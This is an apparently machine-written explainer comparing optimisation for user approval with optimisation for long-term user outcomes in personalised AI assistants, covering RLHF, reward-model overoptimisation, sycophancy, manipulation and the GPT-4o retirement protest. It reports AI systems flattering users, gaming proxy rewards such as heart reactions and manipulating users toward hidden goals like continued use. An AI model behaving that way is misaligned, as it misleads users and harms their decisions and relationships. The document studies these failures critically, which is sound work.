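# Optimising for User Approval versus User Outcomes in Personalised AI Systems

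## What approval signals measure and how AI systems learn from them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT increasingly adapt to their users, and developers train and judge them largely on what those users appear to like. An approval signal is any sign that a user liked or accepted a response, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, continued use, or consent to being guided. A user outcome is what happens to the user's beliefs, goals, relationships or well-being after the conversation. The two often agree, but when they conflict, developers have to decide which one the system should optimise for.

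Suppose a user has quarrelled with a friend and asks an assistant whether to send an angry message. The assistant could validate the user by saying that the friend behaved badly, the anger is fair and the user should send it. Or it could ask what the user wants to happen once the friend has read the message, and whether sending it would still seem right in the morning. Suppose 80% of users give the validating reply a thumbs-up and 60% give one to the questioning reply, but a week later 50% of the users who got validation regret what they did, compared with 20% of those who got questions. A system optimising for approval would choose the validating reply, while one optimising for outcomes would choose the questioning reply if regret is a fair measure of how things turned out. What makes a life go better is disputed.

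Although the percentages are invented, the situation does occur. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found users who had sent messages the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

### What each kind of signal reports

Satisfaction signals are ratings, emoji reactions and choices between side-by-side answers. They measure how a reply struck someone just after they read it. In the example, the user gives the thumbs-up before the friend has seen the message, so it can't reflect the friend's reaction. Most users also leave no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions on Meta's chatbot, which appeared on only about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations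 and conversations where people bonded with the AI, and users often left them as a friendly way to end a chat.

Continued use covers whether someone writes another message, returns the next day or keeps a subscription. This evidence comes in over days or weeks, so it can reflect consequences that a rating misses, but it doesn't show why a person came back. Our user may return because the talk with the friend went well, or because the friendship is over and they now confide in the assistant instead. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness, but also writes that less time in the product often means it worked. Both can be true, so the raw numbers are hard to interpret.

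A reply designed to encourage continued use would differ from both replies above. *Are you the customer, or the product?*, a blog post from the AI-safety nonprofit LawZero, gives an example addressed to a user who wants to quit a job and day-trade. The reply contains several open questions, an offer of company "day or night" and a proposal for a daily check-in, but no opinion on the plan.

Satisfaction and continued use also do not always rise together. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Yet the models they trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to bring conversations to a close, which a developer seeking return visits would be unlikely to want.

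Consent signals record that a user agreed to be guided or persuaded. The user can agree beforehand (with an instruction such as "talk me down when I'm angry"), during the conversation, or afterwards, by saying the influence was welcome. Unlike ratings and visits, these signals show that the user permitted a kind of influence, but not whether the user understood how it would feel at a difficult moment. Agreement given afterwards is weaker evidence because the persuasion itself may have produced it.

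Developers rely on these signals partly because reactions are cheap to collect, as LawZero points out, while finding out whether an answer benefited anyone is slow and expensive.

### From approval to behaviour

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, then adjust it with feedback, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt or rate single replies. Because people can't judge every reply the model writes during training, developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This preference model, or reward model, scores each reply.

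For comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of replies A and B, and P is the probability that a person picks A. If the validating reply (A) scores 2 and the questioning reply (B) scores 1, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that 73 people in 100 will pick the validating reply. Training works in reverse, starting from the choices people made and adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities fit. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is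 actually wanted. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true or how it affects the user later.

A model can learn from ratings of individual replies, without comparing pairs. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million examples to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart. In the angry-message case, a perfect classifier of thumbs-up would output 0.8 for one reply and 0.6 for the other.

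Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to change what the assistant does. The model writes replies, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which each reply's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is how hard the developer optimises, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the starting model validates half the time, and a validating reply scores 2 while the alternative scores 1. With $\beta$ = 1, the trained model validates 73% of the time, the same share as the people who preferred validation. With $\beta$ = 3, it validates 95% of the time, so its replies rarely reflect the preference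 of the other 27%.

Best-of-N selection has a similar effect. The system samples N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If half of all replies validate the user, and every validating reply outscores every questioning one, the best of four will be validating in 15 cases out of 16. A developer can use this method when answering users or, as Han and colleagues did with N = 4, use the selected replies as training data. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with both methods, optimisation makes a trait more common when replies with that trait are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Whether flattery is such a trait depends on how people actually rate replies.

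Real systems combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the company's considerations. How much weight approval gets therefore matters as much as whether it is included.

### Why hard optimisation widens the gap

Among ordinary replies, a decent proxy correlates with the real goal. But optimisation selects for high proxy scores, and the top-scoring replies include a disproportionate number whose scores overstate how well they serve that goal. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

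*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common (49% each), with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare (2%) and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the reward model scores highly. The outputs receive rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the rare, bad output scores highest. With best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, average acceptability is 0.74 for a single draw, 0.84 for the best of 4, 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.47 for the best of 100. It rises at first because a few draws are usually enough to avoid the mediocre output, then falls because a large sample usually includes the bad one.

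Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ measures how far the replies have moved from those of the starting model and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and further optimisation lowers the gold score. Larger proxies and more training data reduced this decline.

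Han and colleagues optimised a live model for heart reactions from users. Their most heavily optimised version received 28% more hearts, up from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model learned to end conversations because people liked ones that ended well.

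Better preference models would help with failures like that one but not with the angry message, because even a perfect predictor of thumbs-up would rank validation above questioning. Optimising harder against that predictor would give users the validating reply more reliably, even though half of them regret it. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment covers only the mismatch between a preference model and its labels, not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

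### Three routes of personalisation

The discussion so far has treated all users as if they had the same preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues against this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average gives direct answers, which suit the 40% badly. Personalisation means adapting responses to an individual user, using a profile, a memory of past conversations or that user's own feedback.

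A profile is a description of the user that the model reads before it answers. Users can write their own, as with the custom instructions that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions, or the system can infer one. Memory adds earlier conversations, or summaries of them, to the model's input and needs no retraining. Systems often combine profiles and memory. *HyperTrace* (2026), for example, infers a profile from past interactions. One of its tests of the profile is whether an agent that reads it can predict which reply the user will choose, which measures approval even if the profile is accurate.

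Some methods use each user's feedback to learn how to score responses for that user. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry predictor to each user's comparisons. Because one person rarely supplies many comparisons, *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds each user's score as a weighted sum of shared base scores. For a new user, it adjusts only the weights, starting from values tuned on earlier users' data so that they adapt quickly.

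In the angry-message case, suppose the 80% and 60% approval rates are averages across two groups of equal size. Users who like validation give a thumbs-up to 95% of validating replies and 45% of questioning ones, while users who like a challenge give 65% and 75%. Without personalisation, a system optimised for approval validates everybody. With personalisation, it validates the first group and questions the second, which raises average approval from 80% to 85%. If regret depends only on the reply, average regret also falls from 50% to 35%, although the system was not optimised to reduce it.

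Only the users who like a challenge benefit, however. Those who like validation still regret it half the time, and the approval margin in favour of validating them has grown from 20 points to 50. A system that aims to improve outcomes could instead use the same knowledge to open the questioning reply with a sentence or two about how hurtful the quarrel must have been.

### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

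Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant. Researchers often measure it against an answer key. For instance, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic when the model echoes a false claim even though it answers a neutral question correctly. There is no answer key for an angry message about a quarrel. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that can work without one. It counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages the reply's accuracy, scrutiny or balance. Replying "That sounds painful" to the angry message is ordinary empathy, but "You're right, she deserves it" is sycophancy when the assistant has heard only one side of the quarrel and asked no questions.

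Persuasion is communication that changes what a person believes, wants or does. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the process of manipulation is always harmful, whether or not the person ends up worse off.

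The questioning reply is persuasion if it changes the user's mind, and rational persuasion if it does so with considerations the user can weigh. The validating reply is sycophantic. It also persuades if the user was undecided, but a user who had already decided to send the message may only hear their own view repeated. Flattery becomes manipulation when it serves a hidden end, such as bringing the user back tomorrow. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats an undisclosed objective that the user has not consented to as central to manipulation. An assistant that invents a statistic about friendships ending over angry messages manipulates the user, even if it means well and the user is later glad not to have sent one. Many cases are less clear, and Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a sharp boundary when a speaker selects true facts to support one side.

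Researchers and developers broadly hold three positions on what a personalised system should aim for. Some think it should give users what they approve of, because users are the best available judges of what helps them. Others think it should aim for users' long-term outcomes, even when that earns fewer thumbs-up now. A third group puts limits on influence first, and holds that the system should not pursue any aim by concealment or by exploiting a user's weaknesses.

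## The case for optimising what users approve of

The first argument for optimising for approval is that the user knows things the assistant doesn't. In the angry-message example, the assistant has read a few lines about a quarrel, while the user knows the friend, how earlier quarrels ended and whether the friendship is worth saving. In the invented figures, half of the users who got validation did not regret what they did, and an assistant that questions everybody would second-guess them too.

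Adults also have a right to make their own choices, including bad ones. This view, anti-paternalism, draws on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits interference with a person's choices only to prevent harm to others. In *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive used that phrase, which expresses a similar idea, to explain why ChatGPT would let verified adults generate erotica. But Mill's principle doesn't by itself settle the case of the angry message, because the friend who receives it hasn't chosen anything.

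Approval is also easier to observe than welfare, and any measure of welfare requires somebody to decide what counts. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness and, according to The Decoder, also expects people to pay for a tool that helps them. A company that misjudges what its users like will lose them, but it may never find out that it has misjudged their welfare.

Finally, a developer that doesn't optimise for approval has to optimise for something else, and that will usually be its own idea of what is good for people.

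### Aligning a model to one person

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the usual arrangement as the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Typically fewer than 100 people, following guidelines that a few developers and researchers wrote, give the feedback that shapes a model hundreds of millions use. Kirk and colleagues add to Gârbacea's objection to averaging by asking who has the power to decide which values a model follows.

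They explore an alternative they call personalised alignment. An ordinary language model gives each next word a probability that depends on the words so far, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. In a personalised model the probability also depends on the user, $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers. They compare this to having a suit made to fit its owner instead of buying one off the shelf that may fit people of average build.

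A better fit matters most to people far from the average. Kirk and colleagues mention that WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system, favoured Western and American reference points when asked what a wedding looks like. Personalisation could also serve people who write in a dialect or have a disability, and it gives users some control over a technology whose values are otherwise set in advance.

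The risks often come from the same features as the benefits. People may rely too heavily on a very useful assistant, or become attached to an empathetic one and tell it more than they should. A model that adapts to someone's opinions may keep confirming them. Inferring preferences from demographic or geographic data puts people into categories they never agreed to.

Kirk and colleagues therefore propose three levels of control. The law prohibits some things for everyone, such as material that incites genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits, so one might allow political jokes that another forbids. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style. Under this scheme, users would mostly decide for themselves how much validation they get, since validation breaks no law and the main risk is to the person who wants it. But Kirk and colleagues do not claim that users would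 endorse the results on reflection, particularly when the system infers their preferences from behaviour. Their argument about who should decide is strong, but it does not show that people usually decide well.

### What users notice and what they like

User approval would be a poor target if users couldn't tell flattery from help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. Many users noticed the flattery and resented it. Some tested ChatGPT by pitching deliberately weak business ideas or pretending to be someone else, and others reworded a question or compared the answers with those of rival systems. Users also wrote custom instructions asking for criticism, learned to skip the compliments, or switched to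 another assistant. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts against sycophancy.

Other users welcomed the same behaviour. By a count based on word lists, 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% was negative. People dealing with trauma, depression or isolation described validation as support they lacked elsewhere. The same person can have both reactions, like the user quoted in the title of Caddy (2026), *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*.

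These percentages are rough, and a forum discussion about flattery over-represents people who have noticed it. One Reddit user was convinced that a project would succeed, then abandoned it after realising that ChatGPT's praise meant nothing. Before that realisation, the user's approval would have looked the same as anyone else's.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) separates the parts of sycophancy that people like from those they don't. Across three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a chatbot and another person and rated the chatbot. The resulting eight-item scale has three facets: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In the two studies that tested this scale, participants who rated the chatbot as more sycophantic also rated it as more empathetic (correlations of 0.32 and 0.24). Obsequiousness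 was associated with lower trust (−0.26 and −0.34) and less intention to use the chatbot, while excitement was associated with more of both.

Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02) or intention to use, though it was associated with perceived empathy (0.34 in both studies). So these participants rated chatbots lower for fawning but not for agreeing uncritically. If ordinary ratings follow the same pattern, optimising for approval would remove the compliments that irritate people but leave an assistant that rarely challenges them. However, the participants were reading somebody else's conversation, and people may react differently when a chatbot agrees with their own views.

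### The GPT-4o protest

The best-known conflict between users' approval and a developer's judgement concerns GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said the old model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

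In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights (27.7%, against 14.9% of the others), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". For a defender of optimising for approval, the central complaint is that a company had decided it knew what its customers wanted better than they did.

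The protest also lasted long enough that it is hard to dismiss as a passing impulse. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights (a post could give two reasons). OpenAI nevertheless retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, acknowledging in its announcement that some subscribers had preferred its conversational style and had needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). In October, eight months later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that campaigners were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let others run it.

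Critics take the strength of the protest as evidence against the model. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that ChatGPT's warmth made it less reliable and could harm vulnerable users, and cites a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to fight its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself.

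That argument isn't enough on its own, because people also fight to keep things that are good for them. But the protest can't show that approval is the right target either. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time of the final retirement, about 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, although most users no longer had that choice. Neither Lai nor Wu measured whether the protesters were better off with the model.

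The case also weakens the argument from the market. Dissatisfied customers put pressure on a company by leaving, but users who are deeply attached to its product may be the least able to do so. No competitor could offer GPT-4o to the users in this case. One wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives.

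Storyboard18's *AI dangers* quotes Altman saying in August 2025 that OpenAI would be proud if people's life satisfaction rose over years, but that it would be bad if they felt better after talking while being "unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term well-being". A thumbs-up can't show which of these is happening.

### When people choose against their own interests

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how behaviour can mislead even a developer who cares only about users' welfare. Its example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl.

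Their model divides a user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Let $q$ be the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has an interest in continuing, and $p$ the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Each item is worth $v$ to the reflective self while its interest lasts, and the time spent on it would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. The expected length of a session and the user's expected net benefit are then:

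$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items that follow, when the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. With $v = 2$ and $W = 1$, the numbers work out like this:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit to user |
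|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that tries either of the middle two designs sees sessions grow from five items to eight. Because one design leaves the user better off and the other worse off, the platform can't tell from session length whether it has helped the user.

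The last row bears on the argument that people come back to what helps them. In this model, users foresee how a visit will go and stay away if they expect it to leave them worse off, so a returning user is at least no worse off than one who never came. But if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, and it maximises session length, it ends up at the point where the user's benefit is zero, beyond which the user would quit. If users predict their own behaviour correctly, which is a generous assumption, return visits therefore rule out net harm, but they don't show that anyone benefits.

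Chatbots can produce the same pattern. A user with health anxiety wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which prolonged the spiral. Ratings may be a better measure than session length here, because clicking a thumbs-up requires a small decision, but someone who rates a reply in the middle of a quarrel is unlikely to be thinking carefully.

A defender of approval can object that Kleinberg and colleagues simply stipulate that the reflective self is the real one. They do adopt its point of view, but they don't treat every temptation as bad. A platform can safely keep offering some kinds of tempting content. They also show that when more tempting content is also sufficiently more valuable, the user does best with some temptation.

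### Whether users can steer the system

Users might correct the problem themselves by ignoring what they don't want until the system learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what this would require of them. In its account, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive self decides for how long. An algorithm designed to prolong engagement observes this behaviour and adapts to it. One example is a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong the conversation but delay progress.

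Suppose a tempting reply is worth 9 to the user and a better one is worth 10, but the tempting one holds attention for longer. Other users like the tempting kind, so the system offers it by default, and only a flat refusal will change its mind. Refusing costs the user 9 now and gains 1 in every later round, which takes nine more rounds to pay off. In general, steering is worthwhile only for a user who looks ahead more than

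$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

rounds, where $r_b$ is the value of the better reply and $r_a$ that of the tempting one. Here that is 10 rounds. If the tempting reply were worth only 5, it would be 2. Users who don't look that far ahead take what the system offers, and it goes on serving its own objective.

A way to signal displeasure reduces the foresight a user needs, even if using it is a nuisance. Suppose the tempting reply holds attention twice as long, and the user can press a "not this" button, which subtracts 1 from the value they get. The user can then accept the tempting reply just under half the time, keeping about 4.5 of its value, and press the button to signal displeasure. With 1 subtracted for the button, the first round yields 3.5 instead of 9, a loss of 5.5, and the required foresight falls from 10 rounds to 6.5.

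The custom instructions Reddit users write resemble such a button and show that some people do steer. But the burden falls on users, and those who most need to resist temptation are likely to find it hardest to look ahead. Shirali also assumes that users know what each reply is worth to them and that the algorithm has a complete model of their strategies. The user who believed ChatGPT's praise did not know what it was worth. Memory could make steering more worthwhile, since one refusal might improve many later conversations, but the same person may want comfort one day and criticism another.

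### From approval to considered preferences

Defenders of approval can respond by moving from what users like in the moment to their considered preferences, meaning what they would want after reflection, with the relevant facts and without pressure. The user is still the authority, but their considered judgement counts for more than their immediate reaction. Altman already leans this way in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*, where he says that treating adults like adults will sometimes include pushing back so that they get "what they really want".

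This version handles the chips and the angry message much better, but it loses the position's main practical advantage, because nobody can count considered preferences the way they count thumbs-up. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue that algorithms should infer what people want instead of only predicting what they will do. They imagine a "smart" pantry that learns a household's preferences by watching what it eats. Such a pantry would presumably keep buying the chips. To do better, its designer needs a theory of which choices reflect what the household wants. An assistant's developer needs the same kind of theory about users, and being too confident in it leads to the paternalism that this position was meant to avoid.

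Asking users directly reduces the guesswork. An assistant could ask users, when they are calm, how they want it to respond when they are angry. It could also ask a week later whether its advice still seems good. These answers are approval signals too, but users give them when they are better placed to judge.

This view still differs from aiming at outcomes. Suppose the user has calmed down, heard the friend's side and still wants to end the friendship. On this view the assistant should help write the message, even if the developer has good evidence that people who do this end up lonelier.

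## The case for optimising long-term outcomes

If people who end a friendship tend to become lonelier, a system that optimises for outcomes should consider that before it helps a user write a message ending one, even if the user would rate the help highly. Trusted advisers already work this way. A good therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a mentor who praised every idea would be of little use. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons to argue that language model companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Approval would remain the target for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can usually judge the result at once.

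The argument is most convincing when harm builds up even though each rating is accurate. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. Their productivity rose at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Each answer may have deserved a good rating, but the harm came from the specialists no longer practising some of their skills, which nobody would notice while rating a single answer.

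### Three choices and an opt-in mode

Anderson and colleagues argue that any training objective determines the period over which to measure well-being, whose interests count, and what role the assistant plays, often without anyone having decided these things.

Evaluations of personalised AI systems now usually end with the reply. Anderson and colleagues would instead follow users for days or weeks and measure regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Training on ratings also ignores the interests of anyone who doesn't rate the reply, such as a friend who receives an angry message from the user. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harming other people and check whether a system flatters some groups of users while challenging others.

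AI assistants usually comply with a request unless a safety rule prohibits it. In the proposed mode, the user picks one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge carries out the request, a collaborator thinks it through with the user, and a coach challenges it when that matters. If the user asked for help with an angry message to a friend, the concierge would draft it and the collaborator might suggest other ways to raise the complaint. The coach might point out that the user said last week that they wanted to keep this friend. The coach would have to give a short reason for any challenge, based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

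An assistant's role can stop suiting the user partway through a conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of users who mentioned lost sleep and growing distress while the assistant kept replying in the same enthusiastic tone. They want the mode to look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could then slow down, point out the pattern or ask whether the user would like it to take a different role.

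One objection is that people will find such an assistant preachy and stop using it. Making the coach mode optional largely answers this, but it also limits whom the mode can help, because people who mainly want validation will probably stay with the concierge. People who foresee in a calm moment that they will need challenging can choose the coach, although whether that choice counts as valid consent is a separate question.

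A second objection is that product design would suffice. A company could offer the three roles through a menu and written instructions to the model, which are quicker to change than the model's training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would still tend to depart from those instructions, and that later updates could weaken their effect. That is plausible, but they offer no experiment comparing a coach given written instructions with one trained for the role. Their case for measuring outcomes is stronger because it holds whichever method a company uses. A coach that challenges people may help them no more than one that flatters them, and a company can only find out by measuring outcomes.

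### What "better off" means

To check whether its system makes users' lives go better, a company needs some idea of what "better" means. On hedonic accounts, well-being consists of pleasure, satisfaction and freedom from suffering. On desire-based accounts, it consists of getting what one wants, or would want if better informed. On flourishing accounts, some things, such as close relationships, knowledge and the development of character, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

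These accounts can differ on the user who wants to end the friendship even after reflection. On a desire-based account, ending it makes the user better off, but on a hedonic account it doesn't if the user ends up sad and lonely. If the assistant then keeps the user company every evening and the loneliness disappears, the hedonic objection no longer applies, but on a flourishing account the user has still lost something important.

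Anderson and colleagues propose to track outcomes that many people would accept, including less regret, better relationships and more accurate beliefs, without committing to any of these theories. But the choice of measure still favours one theory or another. A question about regret mostly tests whether people got what they wanted, a mood questionnaire tests how they feel, and a count of close friends tests one part of flourishing. When the measures conflict, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

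This strengthens the objection that optimising for long-term outcomes is paternalistic. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that assistants should not harm users' well-being, but takes no position on whether they should aim to raise it. A system can pass every test for harmful output and still flatter its users. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares most existing safety work to a psychology that studies only illness. It calls for AI systems that stay safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing.

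They also suggest that a system with positive aims might avoid sycophancy as a by-product, so developers would not have to patch each fault in turn. This is still a hypothesis about AI, which they support by analogy with positive psychology, where work on people's strengths has reduced psychiatric symptoms.

Laukkonen and colleagues address paternalism by distinguishing guidance that users authorise to help them pursue their own higher goals from goals that someone else sets for them. They also want many institutions and communities to shape what AI systems promote, so that no single laboratory decides what a good life is. As a precedent, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

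Authorisation works well when the user has stated a goal that the coach can appeal to, but it doesn't help when the user has thought it over and rejected the goal. The coach must then either defer, as an advocate of considered preferences would recommend, or keep pressing. Anderson and colleagues let the user overrule the coach, so in practice their proposal is closer to considered preferences than the talk of optimising well-being suggests. It still differs because the coach can first tell the user how such decisions tend to turn out, and the developer judges the coach by what happens afterwards. Anderson and colleagues also concede that an opt-in doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels steer people too.

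### Late and sparse outcomes

Even after a developer has settled on a measure, outcomes are harder to learn from than ratings. Suppose the user talks to the assistant 20 times in the month after the quarrel, and then the friendship ends. The assistant may have given 200 replies, and training has to make some of them less likely. But the cause could be one reply, several together or something the friend did. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that, as the time horizon grows, training drifts towards plentiful signals such as engagement or perceived helpfulness.

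A small effect also takes many people to detect. If a new way of replying lowers the share of users with regrets from 50% to 48%, a developer needs follow-up answers from nearly 10,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between thumbs-up rates of 80% and 60% takes only about 80 users in each group. A large provider can find enough users, but those who answer may not be typical. For example, someone who has just lost a friend partly because of the assistant may not want to answer the company's questions.

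Critics add that following people's lives for weeks is intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, and propose follow-ups that users consent to and that collect as little data as possible. Developers could begin with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using the answers to evaluate systems at first, and only later to train them. Researchers have already measured well-being after AI advice in trials, so such measurement is feasible on a small scale. Anderson and colleagues also point out that companies already optimise for engagement, and that nobody audits how this affects people's lives.

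That reply justifies trying, but the history of recommender systems gives reason for caution. According to Denton and colleagues, platforms that had optimised for clicks later turned to "long-term value", which most of them measured by whether users kept coming back. Tracking an approval signal over a longer period therefore doesn't by itself make it a measure of user outcomes.

### Three kinds of training signal

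Anderson and colleagues describe three signals that developers could train on, which differ greatly in cost. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation. A preference model that scores one reply at a time never penalises this repetition.

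Behavioural markers are the easiest signal to collect. A developer scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's view, or comforts them without endorsing their interpretation. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest markers in the user, including changes in their sense of autonomy and whether they are learning to do a task alone. Markers that apply to single replies largely avoid the credit-assignment problem, but researchers still have to check that they predict real outcomes. A model heavily optimised for these markers might learn to end every reply with "How do you think she sees it?", which would score well but soon irritate users.

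A value model requires more resources. It uses the conversation so far to predict how things will turn out, for example by estimating the chance that the user will later report regret. The developer needs real outcomes from some users to train it, but can then apply it to other conversations. If predicted regret falls after a particular reply, the developer can give that reply some credit weeks before the outcome is known.

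The signal that takes the most time and data to collect comes from comparing whole histories of what the user and the assistant said about a problem. The developer trains the system to favour histories that end with the user seeing the problem clearly over those that end with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The Bradley–Terry model still applies, with two histories in place of two replies. Nobody has to guess which reply mattered, but comparing two histories of 60 replies each gives only one judgement for 120 replies, after weeks of waiting.

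### What reward shaping can and cannot do

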